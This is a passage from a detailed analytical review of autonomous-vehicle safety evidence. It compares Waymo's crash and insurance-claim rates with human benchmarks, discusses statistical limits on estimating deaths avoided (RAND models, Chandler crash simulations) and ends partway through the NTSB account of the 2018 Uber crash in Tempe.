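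### Why the two human benchmarks disagree

The institute's 81% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the 82% in Waymo's latest release. But the institute and Waymo have different estimates of how often human drivers have such crashes, especially in San Francisco.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's figure divided by IIHS's |
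|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

Waymo raises its injury rate for human drivers by 47% to allow for unreported crashes, but Teoh and colleagues make no such adjustment. The adjustment is enough to account for the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 4.56 without it, which is 3.6 times the institute's rate for injury crashes and nearly twice its rate for all police-reported crashes.

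Geography probably explains much of the rest of the gap. The institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's driverless cars then stayed roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo reweights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. If this reweighting raised the San Francisco benchmark by 29%, as it did the fleet-wide benchmark in 2024, the remaining gap would be a factor of 2.8.

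Problems in the records could also have lowered the institute's figure. Many California crash records had no coordinates, so the researchers matched place names to maps as best they could, and any crashes they missed would make human drivers look safer. The federal estimate of human mileage in the area jumped by 29% in 2024, and the researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. The injury rate fell from 1.39 to 1.09 per million miles that year. That drop is too small for the choice of years or the odd mileage figure to explain more than a small part of a fivefold gap. Differences in definition matter even less. For example, the institute included all types of vehicle, but passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

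Teoh and colleagues consider the wider area a fair comparison because people drive all over it. Their human rate is probably too low for a taxi fleet that mostly worked in the dense centre. But 6.71 may still be wrong, and the published figures are not enough to work out how much each difference contributes.

The near match between 81% and 82% is partly luck. Waymo's injury rate is 0.28 per million miles in the institute's study and 0.67 in its own data, mainly because the institute left out more minor cases. The human rate is also about two and a half times as high in Waymo's data, so the two differences almost cancel out. They do not cancel out in San Francisco, where the reductions are 76% and 90%. The studies are also not independent, since both use Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

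Combining the figures from each that are less favourable to Waymo gives a stricter test. The institute's human injury rate, raised only for underreporting, is 2.19 per million miles, and the rate from Waymo's fuller count of its own crashes is 69% lower. The finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore does not depend on either benchmark.

The estimated number of crashes avoided depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark gives nearly 500 fewer injury crashes in the San Francisco area. The institute's rate for human drivers, raised to account for underreporting, gives about 100. The true number is probably between the two.

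Waymo's result for cyclists has the same weakness. Its benchmark predicts 65 injury crashes with cyclists over 271 million miles, and its cars had 9. The institute's human rate predicts only about 14 police-reported crashes with cyclists over that distance, and 9 is not clearly fewer than 14. The evidence of improvement is stronger for pedestrians, where the institute's rate predicts about 23 crashes and Waymo had 7.

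### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims differ from crash data because they depend on who was responsible. A third-party liability claim comes from someone who says the insured driver caused them injury or damage. If a human driver runs into a stationary Waymo, the crash appears in Waymo's crash data but normally produces no successful claim against Waymo.

Swiss Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), has worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared Waymo's claims per mile with those against human drivers matched by zip code. According to Waymo, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles and no injury claims.

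The second study, from 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Both reductions are larger than the 82% in Waymo's crash data, as one would expect if many of its remaining crashes are other people's fault.

The study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo's cars are fairly new too, so some of their advantage might come from the vehicle rather than the software. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars did. Judging by both sets of percentages, the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. A newer car can therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

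Three of the first study's six authors worked for Waymo, as did four of the second study's six, and Waymo published the second study itself. Swiss Re's involvement still makes the studies somewhat more independent, because it supplied data on human drivers that Waymo does not control.

The claims data also have limits. The human benchmark is based on where drivers live, although people often crash elsewhere. It also includes freeways, which makes the comparison harder for Waymo. Waymo's cameras might favor the company by helping it defeat claims that a human driver could not disprove, but some people may be quicker to claim against a rich company.

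### Empty cars

Some of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes from its cars sometimes having nobody inside to get hurt. A human-driven car always has at least a driver, but a driverless car may be empty on its way to a passenger or a charger. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's comparison, 31 were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo involved an injury or an injury of unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had someone inside.

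*Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates the size of the effect across companies. In its sample, someone was hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes, 28% of all driverless crashes, and 44% of crashes where the driverless car had people inside. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the difference between human and driverless crashes. The estimate is rough because cars carrying passengers may take different routes and travel at different speeds than empty cars being repositioned.

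Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, so even a fleet that was always empty could have many injury crashes. It also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% as well.

The airbag result is strong evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole advantage, but they could still explain some of the reduction in injuries. If all 64 crashes in the institute's data had led to injuries as often as the 33 with people inside, Waymo would have had about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. Its reduction would then be about 66% instead of 75%.

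Whether to make this correction depends on the question. A passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied car, but a city also benefits when an empty car injures nobody, as long as the car does not add much traffic.

### Other objections to the comparisons

Critics also say that the average human driver is too low a standard. In Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, Ren Fitzgerald writes that being safer than humans is better than nothing but still not an acceptable standard. Teoh and colleagues likewise say that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

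A stricter standard is to compare Waymo with careful drivers. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a review of human benchmarks by Waymo's researchers, cites an estimate by Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate. Applying that estimate to the institute's figures lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 2.71 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 53% below that. Goodall's estimate is for the whole country, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even careful drivers would crash more often than Waymo.

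Streetsblog also complains that crash studies miss harms that do not involve a collision. Waymo's cars have stopped in bike lanes, passed school buses illegally and blocked emergency vehicles.

Self-driving cars that crash less per mile may not make a city safer if they add to total driving. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's do, and an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before its cars caused a net rise in crashes.

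In its reply, Waymo understates its case in one respect. If its cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, they would need to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. But Waymo also assumes that its service replaces car journeys. If someone takes a Waymo instead of a bus that would have run anyway, the trip replaces no driving and adds some risk.

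### What the records show about other companies

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that most of the evidence for companies other than Waymo is a list of crashes without the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The institute's sample included 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, counting those with a test driver aboard. Cruise's higher count could mean that its cars were more dangerous or that they drove five times as far.

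Of these companies, Cruise left the fullest record, partly because California collected mileage from firms that tested and ran driverless cars there. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these mileage figures for San Francisco. Cruise had 58.6 crashes of any severity per million miles in its driverless pilot and 63.9 after it began full deployment. Waymo had 14.1 over its first million or so driverless miles, and Uber's human drivers had 15.5.

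By that measure, Cruise crashed about four times as often as a human taxi driver. Cruise used a very different human benchmark of 64.9 crashes per million miles. This figure came from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, in cars with equipment that could detect minor crashes. Against that benchmark, Cruise looked about as safe as human drivers.

Scanlon and colleagues find fault with both benchmarks. The state had no standard rules for which crashes Uber had to report, so Uber's figures probably omit many minor ones. The study with instrumented cars recorded more minor crashes, but not enough detail about damage and injuries to match them with driverless crashes. The review also criticises several national comparisons for confusing counts of crashes with counts of crashed vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues all work for Waymo, but their criticisms are sound.

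Comparing Cruise with Waymo avoids the problem, since both drove in San Francisco and reported under the same federal rules. Cruise had about four times as many crashes per mile. Its crashes were also more serious on average. In the institute's sample, 35% of them were police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The Cruise figures come from only about 730,000 miles, and the two fleets may have used different streets at different hours, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

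The institute's data include 53 Zoox crashes of all severities. None happened in driverless operation, because Zoox had not yet opened its service to riders. The data therefore provide little evidence about how its cars perform now without a test driver.

Tesla also launched its taxi service in 2025, too late for the study. Its crash record would be hard to interpret even with full mileage data, because people still supervised most of the service in early 2026. A supervisor who brakes in time prevents a crash that the software might have had alone, so the record for supervised miles reflects both the software and the human. A fair comparison with Waymo would need Tesla's driverless miles and the crashes during them.

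Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run their main services in China, where the American reporting order does not apply. Comparing them with Waymo would require mileage and crash counts that use the same definitions. It would also require a benchmark for human drivers in the Chinese cities where the companies operate, because roads, traffic and police reporting there differ from those in the United States.

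Waymo's good record is weak evidence about how safe any other company's cars are. Cruise's cars had the same SAE automation level and drove on some of the same streets, but their record was much worse.

### Gaps in the federal crash data

The federal reports lack mileage, and the companies filing them describe driverless operation in different ways. When nobody is in the car to drive it, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered "remote". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* shows that a researcher who takes "none" to mean driverless will find 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined.

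Using towing as a sign of a serious crash also overstates how serious driverless crashes are, because companies often collect a car that can no longer drive itself, even if a person could have driven it home. The same paper found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the driverless company's car, and 159 in which one took away the other vehicle. Damage cannot explain the imbalance, since the driverless car was usually the one that got hit.

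The higher damage thresholds introduced in June 2025 should exclude many of the trivial incidents that made up most of the institute's sample. But a light knock can still exceed the threshold if it breaks an expensive sensor, and the change doesn't address human drivers' failure to report crashes. It also makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. The revised form dropped the zip code of the crash, which researchers need to match driverless and human driving by area, but the regulator restored it in September.

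IIHS wants the regulator to do more. In the study's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Three researchers spent a great deal of time reading every narrative from 736 crashes by hand, and the number of reports is growing with the fleets.

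Most of the changes Teoh and colleagues ask for are simple. The regulator should mark one report as the main record for each crash, limit how much text companies can black out, and use the same codes for injuries and crash types as police databases. The form should state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote driver was in control just before impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. States should record the coordinates of human drivers' crashes more consistently, which would help with the mismatch in San Francisco.

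The institute's most important request is that every company report its miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Researchers could then compare Tesla and Zoox with Waymo on the same basis, and could notice within months if one company's crash rate began to rise.

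## Estimating deaths avoided: small counts, simulated crashes and models of waiting

Any claim that driverless cars have saved lives is an estimate, because it compares actual deaths with the number there would have been if people had driven the same miles, which nobody can observe. Waymo's record shows a large reduction in injury crashes whichever human benchmark analysts use. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths because they are so rare, so researchers also use simulated crashes and models of the future.

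### Fatal crashes expected and observed

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of surface streets in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million driverless miles in the study. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none, and a fleet 2.7 times as deadly would have had a 5% chance.

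At the same human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. The table shows what different counts would mean over that distance.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Best estimate, compared with human drivers | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have this few |
|---|---|---|---|
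| 0 | 100% lower | 38% to 100% lower | 0.3% |
| 1 | 83% lower | 7% to nearly 100% lower | 2% |
| 2 | 67% lower | 96% lower to 21% higher | 6% |
| 3 | 50% lower | 90% lower to 47% higher | 15% |

Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash and probably no more than three, because Waymo counts deaths among its serious-injury crashes, and its figures imply three of those in total. So one fatal crash more or fewer changes whether the result is statistically significant.

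The expected figure of six fatal crashes is also uncertain. About a fifth of the human drivers' crashes in the institute's data happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. High-speed crashes are more likely to be fatal, so human drivers on Waymo's mix of streets might have had fewer than six. That would make every row of the table less favourable to Waymo.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. It combines deaths with serious injuries because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer in a count of serious injuries alone.

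The number of deaths the cars could have prevented so far is also small. Even a fleet that never crashed would have prevented only about six fatal crashes over this distance, while Waymo's benchmark implies hundreds fewer injury crashes.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the American nonprofit research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

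Their simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, the fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*), or roughly 3 / *F*

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet that does have fatal crashes would have to drive much further. Measuring its death rate to within 20%, at the same confidence level, would require data on about 96 deaths in crashes involving its cars, since (1.96 / 0.2)² is about 96.

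| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Time needed for deaths at 6 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 11 months |
| Its own rate, to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 28 years |
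| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 36 years |

The last column uses Waymo's estimated weekly mileage for late November 2026. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need about 500 years to reach 11 billion miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

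That conclusion still holds for small improvements, but large ones are much easier to detect. A fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need about 330 million miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, using the institute's human rate and a two-sided 95% test. A fleet with 50% fewer would need about 1.1 billion miles. Waymo probably passed 330 million miles in autumn 2026, so its statement that it has too few miles may soon stop being true.

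The institute's human rate is about twice RAND's, partly because the two measure different things. RAND's rate measures people killed per mile on all roads, including freeways. The institute's measures vehicles in fatal crashes per mile on urban surface streets. It is the better match for a driverless fleet's record, which also consists of vehicles in crashes.

The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock report that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that it had risen to 1.20 by 2024. If a fleet takes decades to collect its evidence, the human rate it beats may be out of date.

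A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objects that RAND's method uses no information about a car except its mileage. Because companies take many precautions before putting a car on the road, the contributor prefers to ask how much the miles add to engineers' existing confidence. This is more realistic, but the answer depends on how much confidence the earlier evidence deserved. If a company overrates its own testing, a few hundred million miles without a death will appear to justify its excessive confidence.

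### Inferring deaths from injuries

One shortcut, which may be misleading, is to assume that deaths fall by as much as injuries. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes applied to fatal crashes, its cars would have had about one fatal crash instead of six. If the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes applied instead, the expected number would be 0.3.

In their work on human benchmarks, Scanlon and colleagues found that fatal crashes are more likely than police-reported crashes in general to involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions. They warn that a good record in minor crashes may not predict the record in severe ones.

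Waymo's large reductions in single-vehicle and pedestrian injury crashes are encouraging, but its reduction in head-on crashes was too small to be statistically significant.

Deaths are also likely to fall, though the size of the reduction is much less certain than it is for injuries. Speeding, drinking, distraction and unbelted passengers are leading factors in fatal crashes. Waymo notes that its software does not speed, drink or get distracted, and that the company requires passengers to wear seat belts.

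### Simulating fatal crashes from Chandler

Simulation lets researchers study fatal crashes without waiting for more of them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of the drivers. Chandler is in the area where Waymo first carried the public without a driver.

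The researchers found 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 92, one of which they dropped because the road had changed. They considered only the first two parties in each crash and left out those that a Waymo car could not sensibly replace, such as pedestrians, motorcyclists and lorries. They also excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or in places Waymo had not mapped. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace.

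An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle moved before the crash. The firm's staff did not know that Waymo would use the results, or for what purpose. The researchers then labelled each driver an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, or a responder, who had to react to it. For example, a driver who turns left in front of oncoming traffic is an initiator, and the oncoming driver is a responder.

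When the researchers replaced the human driver with Waymo's software, they adjusted the car's starting point so that it would hit the other vehicle unless the software acted to prevent it. Otherwise the test would have been too easy. If the human had been speeding, for example, Waymo's car would have reached the junction later and might have missed the other vehicle by luck. The researchers also assumed that the other driver would not brake or swerve, and they ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

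| Role that the software took | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is weak evidence of skill, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or pulled out when they should have waited. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost by definition. The result does show how many deaths come from breaking basic rules of the road.

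The responder cases are more informative. The software avoided 32 of these crashes, 20 without an emergency manoeuvre and 12 by braking or steering hard. In the three unchanged cases, the car was hit from behind, which the driver in front can do little to prevent. In the four crashes the software made less severe, another vehicle turned left across the car's path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these, but only from 48% to 37% in another.

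With only 39 responder cases, chance alone leaves a wide range around the 82% that the software avoided, from about 66% to 92%.

### What a company's simulator cannot prove

The Chandler study has a selection problem because it included only fatal crashes, which every human driver involved had failed to avoid. It leaves out the many times when people in similar danger braked and drove on. If the researchers had replaced each driver with another ordinary person, many of the replacements would have avoided the crash too.

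A fairer test would put the software and a competent human in the same situations. Waymo does this with an imaginary sober, attentive driver it calls "NIEON" (non-impaired with eyes on the conflict). Waymo's data hub describes the comparison but does not give the results.

This standard is harder to beat than the average driver, because no real person is alert all the time. But the result depends on how quickly the modelled driver reacts and how hard it brakes. If its creators set the reaction time too long, the software will look better than it should. The comparison also tests only the response to danger, so it leaves out any benefit from the software avoiding danger in the first place or never being tired.

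The simulations also replay only crashes that humans had, so they can be used to estimate the deaths that the software would prevent, but not the new ones it would cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated crashes may not represent those a widely used driverless fleet would have. For example, a car that stops in a live lane for no good reason might cause a crash that no human driver in Chandler caused in ten years.

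Waymo also built the simulator. It models the sensors' range, field of view and delays, but a real car may misread glare, a reflection or an odd-shaped load in ways its engineers did not think to simulate. All the crashes happened on dry roads, and the software dates from February 2021. The authors say the results are not a full estimate of the cars' effect on safety.

### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

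Evidence about present safety is not enough to decide when to allow self-driving cars, because a strict regulator might prevent some early deaths but delay a technology that would prevent more later. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing automated cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

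A simplified version of the calculation for one year is:

lives saved = deaths without automated cars × automated cars' share of miles × reduction in their death rate

Suppose 40,000 people would die in a year without automated cars. If the cars drive 1% of the miles and are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 40 lives. If they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save 28,800. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, when the cars are both common and very safe. An early launch matters mainly because it could make that happen sooner.

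Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the full model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Its users choose how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when and how widely people adopt automated cars, and how much extra travel automated cars encourage. They also choose how safe automated cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can receive the improvements. The model calculates the deaths that follow from these inputs but does not predict the inputs themselves.

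RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two worked examples.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better than today's drivers by 2035 | Little room left |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
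| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. The early launch saved more lives in all of them over the long run, though sometimes only slightly more, and in most of them over the short run. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the potential gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

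The agreement across 500 futures offers limited reassurance because they all come from one model, and running it with different numbers will not reveal anything its structure leaves out. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

### Whether early deployment makes the cars safer sooner

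Waiting would lead to few additional deaths if the cars could become very safe without wide use. RAND considers this implausible, because the software learns from driving and a small test fleet covers few miles.

Waymo's history suggests that a large safety gain does not require millions of customers. By the company's figures, its injury crash rate was already 85% below the human benchmark after 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with 82% after 271 million. It had passed RAND's 75% threshold, at least for injuries, with a small fleet and a lot of supervised testing and simulation. The comparison is rough because Waymo has since moved into new areas, which may be harder to drive in.

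Wide use may still be necessary to find rare problems, because a test fleet of a few dozen cars might never encounter a city-wide power cut. With airbags too, according to Scanlon and colleagues, early designs endangered some people, and manufacturers improved them after they were on the road. One estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbags up to the start of 2009, while the federal regulator estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017.

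RAND's two studies are also hard to apply together. *The Enemy of Good* favours allowing cars that are 10% safer than people, but the formula in *Driving to Safety* implies that a fleet would need about 51 billion miles to show a 10% lower death rate, which would take Waymo more than 160 years at its late-2026 pace. A regulator therefore could not tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous. Kalra raises this problem in RAND's article, which says that there is no accepted method for judging whether a car is safer than a human driver.

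In practice, applying a threshold of "slightly better than human" would mean relying on test results and trusting the company. This is risky. Cruise, for example, considered its cars about as safe as human ride-hail drivers, despite a much worse record than Waymo's.

### Whether early crashes could stop deployment

In the model, launching early saves the most lives only if deployment continues. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the best policy is probably to launch when the cars are somewhere between 10% better than human drivers and nearly perfect.

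Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes in 2018 and 2023 damaged public confidence and shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. But neither crash stopped the whole industry, and Waymo kept growing after both.

RAND's two examples give a rough idea of how high the risk of a backlash would have to be to justify a late launch. Suppose a backlash would prevent automated cars from saving anyone before 2070, and only an early launch risked one. The early launch would save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%, because 53% of the 1.1 million lives it could save is about 580,000, the number the late launch would save. If a backlash caused only a temporary halt, the threshold would be higher.

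This calculation counts all deaths equally, regardless of when or how people die. Some people would object that the early victims did not agree to take a risk to benefit others decades later, and estimates of total deaths cannot resolve that objection.

### How much extra driving would cancel the benefit

Driverless cars might also increase total travel by making it easier. If cars with 18% of the human rate of injury crashes replaced all human driving, travel would have to grow by about 460%, to 5.6 times its current level (1 / 0.18), before there were as many injury crashes as there are now.

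Waymo's own figure of "over 80%" is very different. It would be correct if driverless cars replaced all of today's driving and people drove the extra miles at the human crash rate, but it is far too low if the extra miles are driverless too.

It is too high, however, while the fleet is small. If driverless cars replace a share *s* of human driving, the growth in total travel that cancels the benefit is:

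*s* × (1 / 0.18 − 1), or about 4.6 × *s*

If self-driving cars replace 1% of human driving, they can prevent only a small number of crashes, and a 4.6% increase in total travel would cancel out that benefit. If they replace about 18%, travel would have to increase by 80% to cancel out the benefit.

Empty miles matter more in practice. Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California, so each mile with a rider took about 1.9 miles of driving. If every ride replaced a private car journey of the same length, injury crashes would still fall by about 65%.

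Some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and those rides replace no driving. With this share of empty miles, injury crashes fall only if at least 35% of riders' miles replace human driving. Under the less favourable estimate of a 69% reduction per mile, the threshold is about 60%. Nobody has shown whether Waymo meets either threshold. The case that it reduces injury crashes is stronger if many of its riders would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, because taxis also drive empty between passengers.

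### Projections of lives saved

The simplest national projection multiplies the 39,345 American road deaths in 2024 by Waymo's 82% reduction in injuries, which gives about 32,000 lives saved a year. It assumes that driverless cars do all the country's driving and that deaths fall as much as injuries. Even if it never crashed, Waymo's actual fleet could prevent only about seven fatal crashes a year at its late-2026 pace.

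RAND's estimate of 1.1 million lives saved by 2070 is more careful because it allows for slow adoption, but it is a scenario, not a forecast. A third estimate, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, is that full deployment could have prevented 1,300 deaths, nearly 5,000 serious injuries and 46,000 minor injuries in California from 2020 to 2022, as Goldin (2024) reports in *New Studies*. No company could have operated on that scale then. Waymo drove only about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022.

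Scaling up from a small fleet can also count the same avoided crash twice. When two human drivers collide, replacing either one with a driverless car might have prevented the crash. It is correct to credit a small fleet with every crash it avoids, but if both cars were driverless, there would still be only one crash to prevent. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so scaling Waymo's 841 fewer injury crashes to the whole country's mileage would greatly overstate the number avoided.

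Road type also matters. Surface streets had 2.7 times as many deaths per mile as freeways in 2023, according to Scanlon and colleagues, so there are fewer deaths to prevent per freeway mile. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to show how many it would prevent. Crash rates also vary by city. Human drivers on Atlanta's freeways have about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, nearly 3.5 times the rate in Phoenix.

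Safety on rural roads and in bad weather is even harder to project. Waymo's record is urban and almost snow-free, so it doesn't show how its cars would handle an icy country road at night. They might do well on rural roads, since many deaths there involve speeding or drinking. But a taxi company has little reason to serve places with few customers, so human drivers may keep driving those roads for a long time.

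Adoption is likely to be slower than it was for earlier safety devices. Manufacturers could fit airbags to every new car they sold, but Scanlon and colleagues observe that driverless systems are mainly confined to commercial fleets. In RAND's scenarios, people buy the cars for themselves, which nobody can yet do.

### Other ways to prevent road deaths

Road deaths can also fall without driverless cars. In 1976 the United States had 3.35 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, nearly three times the 2024 rate. At the 1976 rate, about 110,000 people would have died in 2024 instead of 39,345. Scanlon and colleagues credit vehicle safety technology with a key role in the decline.

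The case for spending on proven measures, such as automatic emergency braking, is that they can reach many drivers quickly. Waymo says this braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. If every car had it, total crashes would fall by about an eighth. Driverless cars with an 82% lower crash rate would have to do about 15% of the country's driving to match that.

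Reducing drink-driving could save more lives. About three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, or nearly 12,000 in 2024. Preventing half of them through alcohol detectors or stricter enforcement would save almost 6,000 lives a year. Driverless cars would have to do about 18% of all driving to save as many, even if their 82% reduction in injury crashes also applied to deaths.

Waymo replies that society does not have to choose between driverless cars and older safety measures. Private investors pay for its cars, so cancelling the service would not free up money for safer junctions. It also points out that lower speed limits, better roads and less drink-driving would make its own rides safer. The reply is sound on public budgets, but cities also have limited road space and regulators have limited staff. Legislators who expect driverless cars to solve the problem may also feel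 less pressure to pass unpopular speeding laws. If driverless cars take 40 years to reach most roads, as in RAND's early-launch scenario, most deaths in the meantime will involve human drivers, and only the older measures can prevent them.

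## Investigations of single crashes

Investigators study individual crashes to learn why driverless cars crash, which crash rates don't explain. They work from the car's logs, which record what the software detected and did, timed to a fraction of a second. Few crashes between human drivers leave such a detailed record.

For each crash, it helps to ask whether an attentive human driver would probably have done better, the same or worse. The answer can differ from the legal finding of fault, because a driver can have the right of way and still fail to brake for someone in plain view. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death in a 2018 crash in Tempe and the worst of the injuries in a 2023 crash in San Francisco. In two Waymo crashes in 2026, the software did better than an attentive driver would have, though that judgement is based largely on the company's own figures.

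### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS). The software was doing all of the driving, while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

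The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 mph. The car had ample room to stop, but its software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
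|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

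The software used an object's past positions to predict its movement, but each time its classification of Herzberg changed, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path from a person's speed, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

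The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the software did not warn her that it had begun. When the second ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard for a crash it could no longer avoid. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

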